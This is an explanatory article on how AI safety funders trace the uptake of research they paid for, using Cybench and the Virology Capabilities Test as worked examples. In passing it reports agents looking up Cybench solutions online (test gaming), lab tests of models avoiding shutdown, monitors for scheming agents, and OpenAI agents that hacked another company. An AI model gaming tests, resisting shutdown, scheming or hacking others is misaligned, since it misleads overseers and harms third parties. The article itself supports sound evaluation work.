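# How funders trace whether the AI safety research they paid for is used by frontier labs and governments

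## What funders pay for and what counts as use

Universities, nonprofits and small research firms do much of the research on making AI systems safer, and foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. Most of this research can lower a risk only if someone with power over a model uses it. That may be a *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or a government that tests or regulates those models. Funders want to know whether their research is used this way. Few have published an answer, and the published answers come mostly from funders and their *grantees*, the people and organisations whose research they paid for.

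Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, described its 2024 work in a letter early in 2025. It wrote that it had put about $25 million into new benchmarks of what AI agents can do, and that some of these were "already being used" by OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments. These users wanted help measuring whether AI systems can assist with cyberattacks and creating pandemics. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal.

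The claim is narrower than it first sounds. Open Philanthropy wrote "some" without giving names or a number, and "used" could mean a single trial or a standing part of every test. It did not write that these users would have had nothing to measure with without the grant, or that anybody acted differently after seeing a score. Anyone who wants to check the claim, or make a stronger one, has three questions to answer: whether anyone used the work, whether the grant led to that use, and whether the use mattered.

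### Following one benchmark

An outsider can partly trace all three for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill built from puzzles used in public hacking competitions. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford University for the computer scientist Percy Liang to lead work on a benchmark of agents' cybersecurity abilities. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy for funding the work. Cybench is the *output*, meaning what the grantee produced. Other grants yield a paper, a dataset, a tool or a trained researcher.

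*Uptake* is the use of a research output by a lab or government, whether or not the use did any good. It ranges from a bare mention to a trial, routine use or a changed decision. The US government has published detailed evidence that it used the Cybench benchmark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the US standards agency NIST, ran the 40 Cybench tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek's R1 and several other models. It then searched the transcripts for agents that had looked up the solution online, and found three cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3. Donovan Jasper, a Cybench co-author, also lists the US and UK institutes as having used it in their tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because that claim comes from a grantee, a careful checker would look for Cybench in the governments' own reports before counting it.

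It is harder to say whether the grant caused the use, because that depends on the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the grant. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) invited applications for agent benchmarks in November 2023, and Open Philanthropy's detailed call gave, as examples of eligible projects, tests that Anthropic had already listed in an appendix to its safety policy. So before any of this money went out, at least one of the later users had said publicly that it would test for dangerous abilities. This can count in the funder's favour, since it directed its money to a known need. But a lab that has promised to run tests will probably find some to run, and if Stanford had not built Cybench, Anthropic or a government might have written or commissioned a substitute, which could have come later or been worse. The grant then deserves credit only for the difference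 between Cybench and that substitute, which is much less than the whole of the use.

An *effect* is a change in risk, or in an important decision, that the use caused. If a lab held back a model because of its Cybench score, that would be an effect, whereas CAISI running the tasks is only uptake. A benchmark can also stop being useful once a model can complete every task, because the score can't show how much more the model can do. In June 2026 testimony, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several frontier labs founded, reported that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every Cybench task. Uptake can be real even when evaluations as a whole are falling short. In early 2025, at about the time Open Philanthropy reported that governments and labs were using its benchmarks, it opened a *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations, under the heading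 that such evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play".

### Where use leaves a record

Most of the public evidence is in a few kinds of document that labs and governments publish. A *system card* is the report that a lab publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards; some labs call it a model card or model report. Anthropic's system cards, for instance, have given scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory questions. A *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The version of Anthropic's policy that Open Philanthropy drew on in its call described tests of whether a model could gather resources, navigate computer systems and avoid being shut down, with tasks that would take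 a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

A benchmark's name in a system card shows that the lab ran it on the model the card describes. A benchmark tied to a threshold in a safety framework is much more directly connected to a decision, because the lab commits in that framework to act on results.

A *government testing body* is a public body that tests AI models, such as CAISI in the United States or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology ministry. In 2024 the two published a joint technical report on a version of o1 that they had tested before OpenAI released it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024; US AISI was CAISI's earlier name). UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes testing an Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, on hacking challenges and simulated multi-step attacks. The institute has tracked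 AI hacking ability since 2023 and has built harder tests as models improved. A testing body may therefore drop an outside benchmark, or build its own, within a year or two of adopting it, so a funder's trace from 2025 may be out of date by 2026.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, against $46 million the year before. (The earlier letter had put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million. On either number, benchmarks for agents took about half.)

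Coefficient Giving's later update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports larger totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026 and $352 million committed in August alone. These totals include security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field) as well as technical research, so both $46 million and $168 million are correct for 2024. Anyone who compares a count of used outputs with a budget has to say which budget, because the choice changes the apparent return almost fourfold.

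The other two funds that matter here are much smaller, and frontier labs help to pay for both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, with philanthropic partners including the investor Jaan Tallinn, and it holds a little over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said the fund's main purpose was to support new tests of models, and provided for an advisory committee that would include experts from AI companies. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, named 11 grantees, selected from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. They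 included SecureBio, funded to test whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research, funded to develop monitors that watch AI agents for scheming.

UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by UK AISI in February 2026, announced £27 million in total funding and a first group of 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. The backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. A second round was due to open in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme that year as "unlikely". The 60 projects are very recent and many are theoretical, so much uptake would be surprising at this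 stage.

With both funds, the funder and the possible user are sometimes the same company. If Anthropic runs a test that the AI Safety Fund paid for, Anthropic is using something it helped to buy. UK AISI similarly runs a grant programme and tests models. This overlap need not be suspicious, since a lab that has paid for research is more likely to know about it, and the grantee may have learned early on what the lab needed. But the lab's praise for the work is not disinterested, and a lab that wanted a test badly enough to fund it might have paid for the same test without the fund.

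The labs' influence over which projects are chosen also matters, and the public evidence about it comes mostly from the labs themselves. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said its money does not influence the Alignment Project's selection process and pays for more projects that have already passed review. This is plausible because AISI was already running the process before OpenAI joined. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a Google DeepMind research scientist among the seven members of the project's advisory board. A lab employee therefore has a say in the programme, though most of the board's members are academics.

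Company grants can also lead researchers to use the funder's product, which is different from the funder using their research. Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases models for anyone to download, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits on its own product, Tinker (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Work done with those credits counts as uptake only if the company, another lab or a government then uses what the grantee found.

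The philanthropists have financial ties to the industry too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on the value of AI companies. Chen worries about what a crash would do to safety funding, but the suspected dependence is also a reason not to treat foundations as wholly outside the industry whose behaviour they are trying to trace.

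### Why funders look

The most immediate reason to trace use is to decide whether to renew a grant. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years. It also recommended more than $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab. It explained the Redwood grant by pointing to the lab's pioneering research agendas and to its chief scientist's part in an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked another company. Praise for the agendas is a judgement of the research, while the chief scientist's part in the investigation is closer to evidence of use. But the investigation used a person's expertise, which a citation search would not have found.

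Funders also need some idea of how past research was used when they choose which areas to fund. Open Philanthropy admitted in its letter on 2024 that it had expanded technical safety funding too slowly. One reason was that it had trouble hiring senior staff. Another was that it had been disappointed with the returns on its earlier grants and was too slow to revise that judgment as better models made new kinds of research possible. A funder can make a similar mistake by treating evidence of past use as a forecast.

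Some funders also depend on donors who can take their money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures. Manifund, a platform through which individual experts hand out grants, raised money for its 2026 programme by arguing that a few successes can prove a programme's value because they make up for many failures. Its example was $143,000 that four people granted in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. The general argument is sound, but the success in this example is a larger grant from another funder, and the example doesn't mention any lab or government using the research. Several funders may also claim the same success, which makes it hard to divide the credit. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, had Coefficient Giving,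 Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Counting citations in papers is an easy way to measure use, and universities have long judged research by it. But it measures use by researchers, while funders want to know about labs and governments. *KaliBench* (2026), a paper presenting a new benchmark for the use of hacking tools, cites Cybench alongside other security benchmarks. A funder can conclude from this that researchers building a similar test knew of Cybench, but not that anyone at a lab or in a government ran it. Even a citation by an AI company may show little. Thinking Machines, for example, cites BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, as background reading in its call for grant proposals.

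Citation counts can miss use by labs and governments, as well as suggest it where there is none. CAISI's account of agents cheating on Cybench is far better evidence of use than KaliBench's reference list, but a count drawn from academic papers would probably miss it because it is a government web page. A lab can also adopt a method in training without naming the paper it came from. An output with few citations may therefore be part of every test a government runs.

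## Planning a trace before the evidence comes in

Labs and governments publish so much about their models that a funder who searches for a grantee's name will often find it somewhere. How strongly a mention suggests that the research was used depends on how likely the mention was to appear anyway, and people estimate that likelihood badly once they have seen the mention. Before searching, a tracer therefore chooses the grants, writes down how each output should reach a user, records dated predictions, and names the evidence that would confirm or refute each step.

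Few funders in any field work like this. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a public webinar, GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, called systematic comparison of a grant's actual and expected results "extremely rare in the grant-making world". GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, provides some of the fullest examples. It can count vaccinated children, which is much easier than learning what happens inside a lab, but a funder of AI safety research could make many of the mistakes GiveWell has made.

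### Choosing which grants to trace

The easiest grants to trace are those that somebody already knows to have succeeded. Coefficient Giving wrote in its letter on 2025 that it had struggled for years to describe its track record, until its team drew up "a short summary of our biggest wins" for the change of name. One of the wins is that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". A list like this can show that a funder has sometimes backed important work. It can't show how often, because it leaves out the grants that led nowhere. (British universities, which pick their own case studies for the national assessment of research, have the same problem.)

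GiveWell also picked its first two cases by hand. According to *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), it wanted grants that were old enough to judge, large or otherwise important, and relevant to upcoming decisions. GiveWell now thinks that $17 million for childhood vaccination in Nigeria averted about 7,900 deaths, against a forecast of 4,300, while a vitamin A grant will avert about 450 instead of 2,200. The selection criteria were sensible, but two hand-picked grants are very weak evidence about the rest of a portfolio.

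A random sample supplies the missing rate. Suppose a funder has made 200 grants, about as many as Coefficient Giving made for technical safety in 2025. It draws 20 at random and finds that a lab or government has at least tried the output of three. The best estimate is that labs or governments have at least tried the output of 15% of all the grants. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 38%. With nine successes in a sample of 60, it would narrow to about 7% to 27%. Even the wider interval is enough to reject a claim that most of the grants led to use. The funder has to keep every grant it draws, including those that are tedious to trace, because dropping them would bring back the old bias.

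A random draw of 20 grants from 200 will usually miss an exceptional one, though, since any particular grant has a one-in-ten chance of being included. If Manifund is right that a few successes make up for many failures, the exceptional grants matter most. A funder can address this by tracing all the largest grants, sampling the others, and weighting the results. If it finds users for six of the ten largest grants and for three of 30 drawn from the remaining 190, the estimate is 6 plus 19, or 25 grants in 200 (12.5%). Pooling the traced grants without weighting would give nine in 40, which is almost twice as high. Size is an imperfect guide to success; Timaeus, for example, began with $143,000. A funder can also trace its known successes, provided it leaves them out of the rate.

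The tracer should also decide in advance what period the trace will cover. GiveWell first reported on the whole $120 million it had given to the vaccination programme, then withdrew that framing as misleading because the programme had not yet spent all the money. It usually waits two or three years before looking back. Julie Faller, a program director there, bases the wait on when the benefits should arrive. They should come soon after the money if a programme delivers medicine directly, and later if the hope is that a government will take over the work. Most research grants are closer to the second case. A sample of last year's grants would mainly measure how long publishing takes.

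### Writing down the path to a user

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed *contribution analysis* for programmes that can't be tested with a controlled experiment. The evaluator begins by writing down each link between the programme and the hoped-for result, with the assumption behind it. For a benchmark, the chain might start with the grantee releasing it in a form that others can run. A lab's testing staff would then hear of it, try it, learn something their own tests had missed, and add the benchmark to the tests they run on every new model. Someone with authority over a release would then see the score in time to act on it.

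After writing down the chain, the evaluator collects evidence on each link and writes up the case that the programme contributed. They then look for weak points in that case and for rival explanations, and collect more evidence. The result is a reasoned judgment about whether the grant contributed, but assigning it a percentage of the credit takes a separate formula.

Rival explanations are easier to test if the tracer picks a comparison early. GiveWell paid Results for Development, a nonprofit, to help Tanzania's government stock health facilities with the antibiotic amoxicillin. Availability rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022, but the government already wanted this and might have achieved it without the grant. GiveWell therefore tracked several medicines that the grant did not target, such as paracetamol. Their availability also rose, but more slowly, which GiveWell took as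 some evidence that the grant had sped up the rise for amoxicillin. A funder of AI benchmarks could likewise list a few comparable benchmarks that it did not pay for and check whether labs adopted them just as quickly.

A written path can also be too narrow. People involved in the Tanzanian project told GiveWell that the grantee had also helped to forecast demand for bed nets and antiretroviral drugs, which nobody had planned. Adam Salisbury, who led the review, concluded that a funder shouldn't rely too heavily on a specific, linear account of what a government will do. Unplanned uses should count in a trace, but the tracer should label them as unplanned, because anyone who looks long enough will find some.

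The path should state what kind of use the funder hopes for. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials use research, distinguished direct use, where a finding helps to settle a particular decision, from a slower change in how people think about a problem. She also described officials who cite research to justify what they have already decided. A lab that adds a safeguard because of a benchmark score is using research directly. If its staff come to see deception by models as worth testing for after years of reading about it, research has changed their thinking, and probably no single paper will get the credit. If the lab cites an outside test to support a release date it had already fixed, the citation will look just like direct use, and only the order of events can distinguish the two.

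The uptake scale below grades direct use. It is this reference's own working device, and no funder or lab has adopted it.

| Grade | Meaning | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The user knows of the output | A dated document from the lab or government that names it |
| Tried | The user ran or applied it at least once | A result, log or account from the user that shows it in use |
| In routine use | It is part of the user's normal work | Results from two separate rounds of testing or training, or a written procedure that requires it and one result |
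| Changed a decision | Someone with authority chose differently because of it | A record from the time of the decision that gives the output as a reason and shows what the alternative was |

A grantee's claim that its work was used is worth following up, but it isn't enough to assign a grade. CAISI's account of running Cybench on several models easily meets the standard for "tried". It supports "in routine use" only if the runs belonged to separate rounds of testing. If a search finds nothing, the right entry is "no evidence found", because a lab may use a training method every day without naming its source. The top grade doesn't imply a good outcome, because a misleading test can change a decision for the worse.

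### Recording dated predictions

Open Philanthropy said in its letter about 2024 that its grantmaking staff "practice making and tracking predictions about core outcomes for grants they approve". The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, still says its grantmakers often do this, although it closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) appears to contain the latest published figures on the accuracy of these predictions. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better.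 Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, compared with the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% every time.

That is only modestly better than guessing. The staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, but they were much worse at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. Prieto also found them overconfident above 90%, where little more than half of their predictions came true, though this finding is based on only eight predictions.

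The figures are even weaker evidence about the uptake of AI safety research, because they cover all of Open Philanthropy's fields together and many of Prieto's examples concern hiring, grant renewal, or whether a trusted expert would like the work. The example closest to uptake is a prediction that an animal welfare group would help secure more than 20 new cage-free commitments. Most predictions took seconds or minutes to write. Prieto acknowledged that the person who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, and that the scored predictions were not a random selection. An investigator who wants a grant approved also has some reason to sound confident.

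GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660. GiveWell's researchers slightly overestimated the chances of events they considered likely, and both GiveWell and its grantees tended to be optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts couldn't be resolved on time because they depended on an analysis that GiveWell hadn't finished.

A usable prediction about uptake therefore names a user, a grade, a date and a public place to look, and somebody other than the grantmaker scores it. For a new cybersecurity benchmark, a funder might write the following on the day it approves the grant:

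- By the end of 2028, at least one frontier lab will report a score on this benchmark in a system card (45%).
- By the end of 2028, a government testing body will have published results from it in two separate rounds of testing (15%).
- By the end of 2028, at least one frontier lab will report a score on a rival benchmark that we did not fund (90%).

The plan includes the prediction about a rival because funders easily misjudge what would happen without them. GiveWell sharply cut its estimate for the vitamin A grant, partly because more children were getting supplements without the campaigns than it had assumed.

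When a prediction fails, the reason matters for the next grant. Salisbury separates shocks that GiveWell could not reasonably have foreseen, such as Covid-19, from those it should have foreseen, such as a presidential election that delayed the rollout of a malaria vaccine in Kenya. Funders should foresee that a benchmark may go unused because models have already solved it, since this has happened often enough to plan for.

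### Deciding what would count as evidence

Political scientists who study single cases often use *process tracing*. They ask what evidence each step of a causal story would leave behind, and how surprising that evidence would be if the story were false. Two of their tests, named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, are especially useful here. A claim must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing proves little. For example, a funder's claim that a benchmark led a lab to delay a model fails unless the lab had access to the benchmark before it decided. In a *smoking-gun test*, the funder looks for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as a memo from the week of the decision that gives the benchmark score as the reason for the delay. Failing to find such a memo would hardly count against the claim, because labs keep them private.

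Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with a case in which there is good evidence that funded research influenced a law. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, whose work included a report by Ash Carter and others on control of the Soviet arsenal. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced a law that paid for dismantling the weapons. The claim that the report influenced the law passes the hoop test because the briefing came before the bill. There is much stronger evidence in the fact that Carter stayed after the meeting to draft the legislation with the senators' staff, and in Nunn's 1995 statement that the report had had an "astounding effect".

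Yet according to Carter's own later account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The evidence that the funded work shaped the law is close to proof, but the evidence that there would have been no such law without it is much weaker. A tracer should write separate tests for these two claims.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose that before searching, a funder thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that its benchmark changed a lab's release decision. Under Bayes' rule, the funder multiplies those odds by the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

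| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system card mentions the benchmark | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| A dated internal record gives the score as a reason for the decision | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

Labs mention many benchmarks that change nothing, so a mention multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability from 10% to 14%. The internal record multiplies the odds by 40, from 1:9 to 40:9, and raises the probability from 10% to 82%. If the search finds neither, the missing mention lowers the probability more than the missing record does.

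The record is strong evidence mainly because it would be unlikely to exist if the score had changed nothing. The table puts that chance at 1%. The record's date matters so much because staff who write up a decision after making it may list every test that happens to support it, as Weiss's account of justification suggests. If that raises the chance from 1% to 10%, the same record moves the belief only to 31%.

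Repeated evidence can also be counted more than once. If five system cards carry the same copied paragraph, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each card would raise the probability from 10% to 46%, although the last four cards add almost nothing. It helps to have two people write down their probabilities separately before the search. If they disagree widely about how often a lab would mention a benchmark it had ignored, that question is worth investigating first.

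### Searching in both directions

*Forward tracing* starts from a grant and looks for later uses of the research it funded. It tends to overstate the grant's influence, because the tracer searches only for that research and misses the other sources the user relied on. *Backward tracing* starts from a practice, such as a lab's test for biological risk, and looks for its sources. It tends to favour ideas with well-recorded origins, so a published paper will probably get the credit for an idea that a lab's staff first heard in conversation. It also misses research that didn't lead to any practice.

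In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense ran one of the largest backward traces to find out what its research money had bought. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment. They traced what was new in each, compared with its predecessor, to 710 research "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They classed 91% of the events as research in technology and the rest as science, and found very little sign that recent basic research without a set purpose had improved the weapons. The department had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge.

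The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded with its own trace. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). Its researchers classed about 70% of the events behind these innovations as research with no practical mission.

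Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams counted only work done since the Second World War, roughly 20 years, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, about 70% of the mission-free research was complete 20 years before the innovation, compared with less than 40% of the mission-oriented research. A 20-year limit would therefore have removed most of the basic science and left most of the applied work. Hindsight's final report put the typical delay at nine years for basic research aimed at a known problem, and at 20 years or more for some of the rest.

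The time limit can't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. Hindsight looked at weapons, while TRACES looked at civilian inventions and let each team decide how to classify events. Hindsight's teams gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor component. Each result also suited the agency that had paid for the study. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes the Pentagon's side and calls the National Science Foundation's studies "very unscientific", an attempt to discredit Hindsight in advance. Many scientists at the time thought Hindsight was the flawed study. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item in *Physics Today*, reported their criticism and added that federal officials drew no direct lesson from Hindsight about the usefulness of basic research in general.

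A funder of AI safety research should choose a time limit and state it before the search. A trace that covers only two or three years will probably find benchmarks, which a lab can run within weeks, and miss theoretical work. A funder that expects AI to change quickly could reasonably choose the short period, but it shouldn't then conclude that theory goes unused.

Hindsight's final report also concedes that "only successes were studied". It nevertheless infers that management styles that appeared less often among the successes must have failed at least slightly more often. The data can't support this, because nobody had counted the failures under any style. Backward tracing alone will always miss the failures. A sounder plan is to trace a random sample of grants forward, then trace a few important lab practices backward to see whether the funder's work appears when nobody is looking for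 it in particular.

The Hindsight teams left a good model for record-keeping. For each event they wrote down who did the work, when and where, who paid, and whether the idea had come from the researchers or the government, along with the documents and people they had consulted. Officials had approved the Lance missile after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates showed that about 41% of the events behind it took place after development had begun.

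Someone independent should repeat part of the search, even if the grantee is honest and careful. GiveWell funded dispensers that let people in several African countries add chlorine to their drinking water, and relied on monitoring by the grantee, Evidence Action. A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use. After further checks, including one by an outside team using the same written protocol in the same places, GiveWell concluded that only about a third as many people were treating their water as it had first estimated. Faller attributed most of the gap to monitoring staff departing from the protocol in which households they visited and how they read the chlorine tests. She described three or four biases that multiplied together. Four errors that each inflate a count by 30% nearly triple it. A grantee's list of its own users can be inflated in the same way if it counts downloads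 as trials, or trials as routine use.

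## Finding funded work in labs' safety documents

A forward trace of a benchmark usually starts with system cards and safety frameworks, where labs often name the tests they ran. Searching for a name is easy, but it is harder to tell from a few lines of text whether the lab ran the test as its makers intended and whether the result mattered to anyone.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a useful example because labs have used it often, under several names and in several forms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The AI Safety Fund supported the work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The 322 questions test whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, and include original photographs and microscope images. They are available to labs' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

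### Collecting and searching the documents

The tracer first chooses the labs and the period to cover, then collects every system card, addendum and safety framework those labs published during that period. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a public collection of the frameworks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) draws on that collection to state that every frontier lab's framework mentions biological risk. Some of the reasoning behind a release may be in another kind of document. For instance, Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model but assesses overall risk in separate reports that cover all its models.

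Labs edit system cards after publishing them, so it helps to save a dated copy of each version. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and a day later corrected its account of what an outside group, Eleos AI Research, had found. In June, it published a card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, and two days later added a credit to the Center for AI Safety. Anyone who had searched only the first version for the center's name could have missed its part in the VCT.

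The search terms should include the grantee, its partners, the test's full name and initials, and any plain description a lab might use instead. Google DeepMind listed a version of the VCT as "VMQA", while OpenAI described it in the GPT-5 card as multimodal virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, has a section titled "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". This is probably also the VCT, because the title is so close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, but a search of the headings for "SecureBio" or "VCT" would miss it. The easiest way to learn these names is to read the whole biology section of at least one card from each lab before searching.

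A matching title can also mislead. The same addendum has a section called "AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction", about predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble. Anthropic also ran a test with that name, in partnership with the company Dyno Therapeutics. Readers can't tell from the title alone whether OpenAI used Dyno's test or built its own test of the same skill.

The record should also include cards with no match. Five matches would suggest that a test had become standard if the funder had checked six cards, but only that a few labs had found it convenient if the funder had checked 60.

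### Coding each mention

For every match, the tracer records five things.

| What to record | Possible entries | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Threshold in a safety framework; reasons for a decision; test results; background or acknowledgements | Labs commit themselves to act on thresholds, but not on background references |
| Whether anyone ran the test | Score reported; run but no score given; only named | A lab may name a test that it plans to use, or has decided against |
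| Who ran it | The lab; the grantee; a government; a contractor | A grantee may run its own test on a model that the lab lends it |
| Version | Questions, answer format, tools allowed, version of the model | Scores from different versions may not be comparable |
| Weight in the conclusion | Decisive; one reason among several; no stated weight | Only a result that altered a decision supports the top grade of the uptake scale |

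Most disagreements between coders will probably be about how much weight the lab gave a result, because labs tend to present many results together and then state a single conclusion.

A funder could copy the procedure that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used for a similar task in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared three system cards with a checklist of what a lab should report about its chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each item separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, and they sent the results to the labs for comment before finishing. A funder could also make sure that at least one coder doesn't know which tests the funder paid for.

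### The record of the VCT

Reed and colleagues found versions of the VCT in all three cards they examined, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the tests that eight developers had described for their leading models. Its comparison shows that the VCT was also used for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Anthropic continued to report the test in its cards in 2026, including the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

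| Model | Date of document | Version of the VCT | What the lab reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | Early question set; pick the one correct answer | 59%, the same as o1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Pick every correct answer | A score, with experts' scores for comparison |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Early question set; pick the one correct answer | A score, without experts' scores |
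| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Questions with images | A score, and separate tests by SecureBio |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Questions without images | A score |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic's older software for running the test | 56%, against 22.1% for experts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic's updated software | 58% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October 2026 | Probably the VCT, in a "multi-select" form | A section of the addendum |

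On the uptake scale, Anthropic and OpenAI routinely use the VCT, and Google DeepMind and xAI have at least tried it. xAI is the only one of the four that didn't help set up the AI Safety Fund, so its use of the VCT is the least open to the objection that labs were only using something they had paid for.

Funders can use these documents to check the common claim that labs have cited an organisation's work. Two senior SecureBio staff, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), wrote in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's previous year, that "all the frontier labs" had cited its tests, either in the system cards for major releases or in their safety frameworks. They named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

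The record supports SecureBio's claim for four of the five labs, and each of those four ran a SecureBio test, which goes further than citing one. For the fifth lab, Meta, the Future of Life Institute found that the company had described expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks, but had not named the tests or explained their methods. SecureBio may still be right about Meta, because its claim also covers safety frameworks and other releases, but until it identifies the document, the entry for Meta should be "no evidence found". Whether the claim holds for "all the frontier labs" also depends on which labs are counted. The institute's comparison includes no named biology test for the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max.

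Mueller and Donoughe reported that SecureBio licenses its tests to several frontier labs and supplies data that labs use to filter their models' training data. A funder can ask SecureBio for a signed licence, which outsiders don't have and which would be good evidence of use at a lab that publishes very little. Licensing also gives SecureBio a commercial reason to advertise how widely labs use its tests.

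In the same review, Mueller and Donoughe wrote that the VCT "was also referenced throughout" a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on biosecurity, AI and biology. Since this claim comes from the grantee, someone should check the hearing record and note who brought the test up. A witness may name the VCT in prepared testimony because they helped build it or work with people who did. If a member of Congress or the committee's staff raised it unprompted, that would be much better evidence that it had reached them. Neither kind of mention would show that Congress had done anything with the test.

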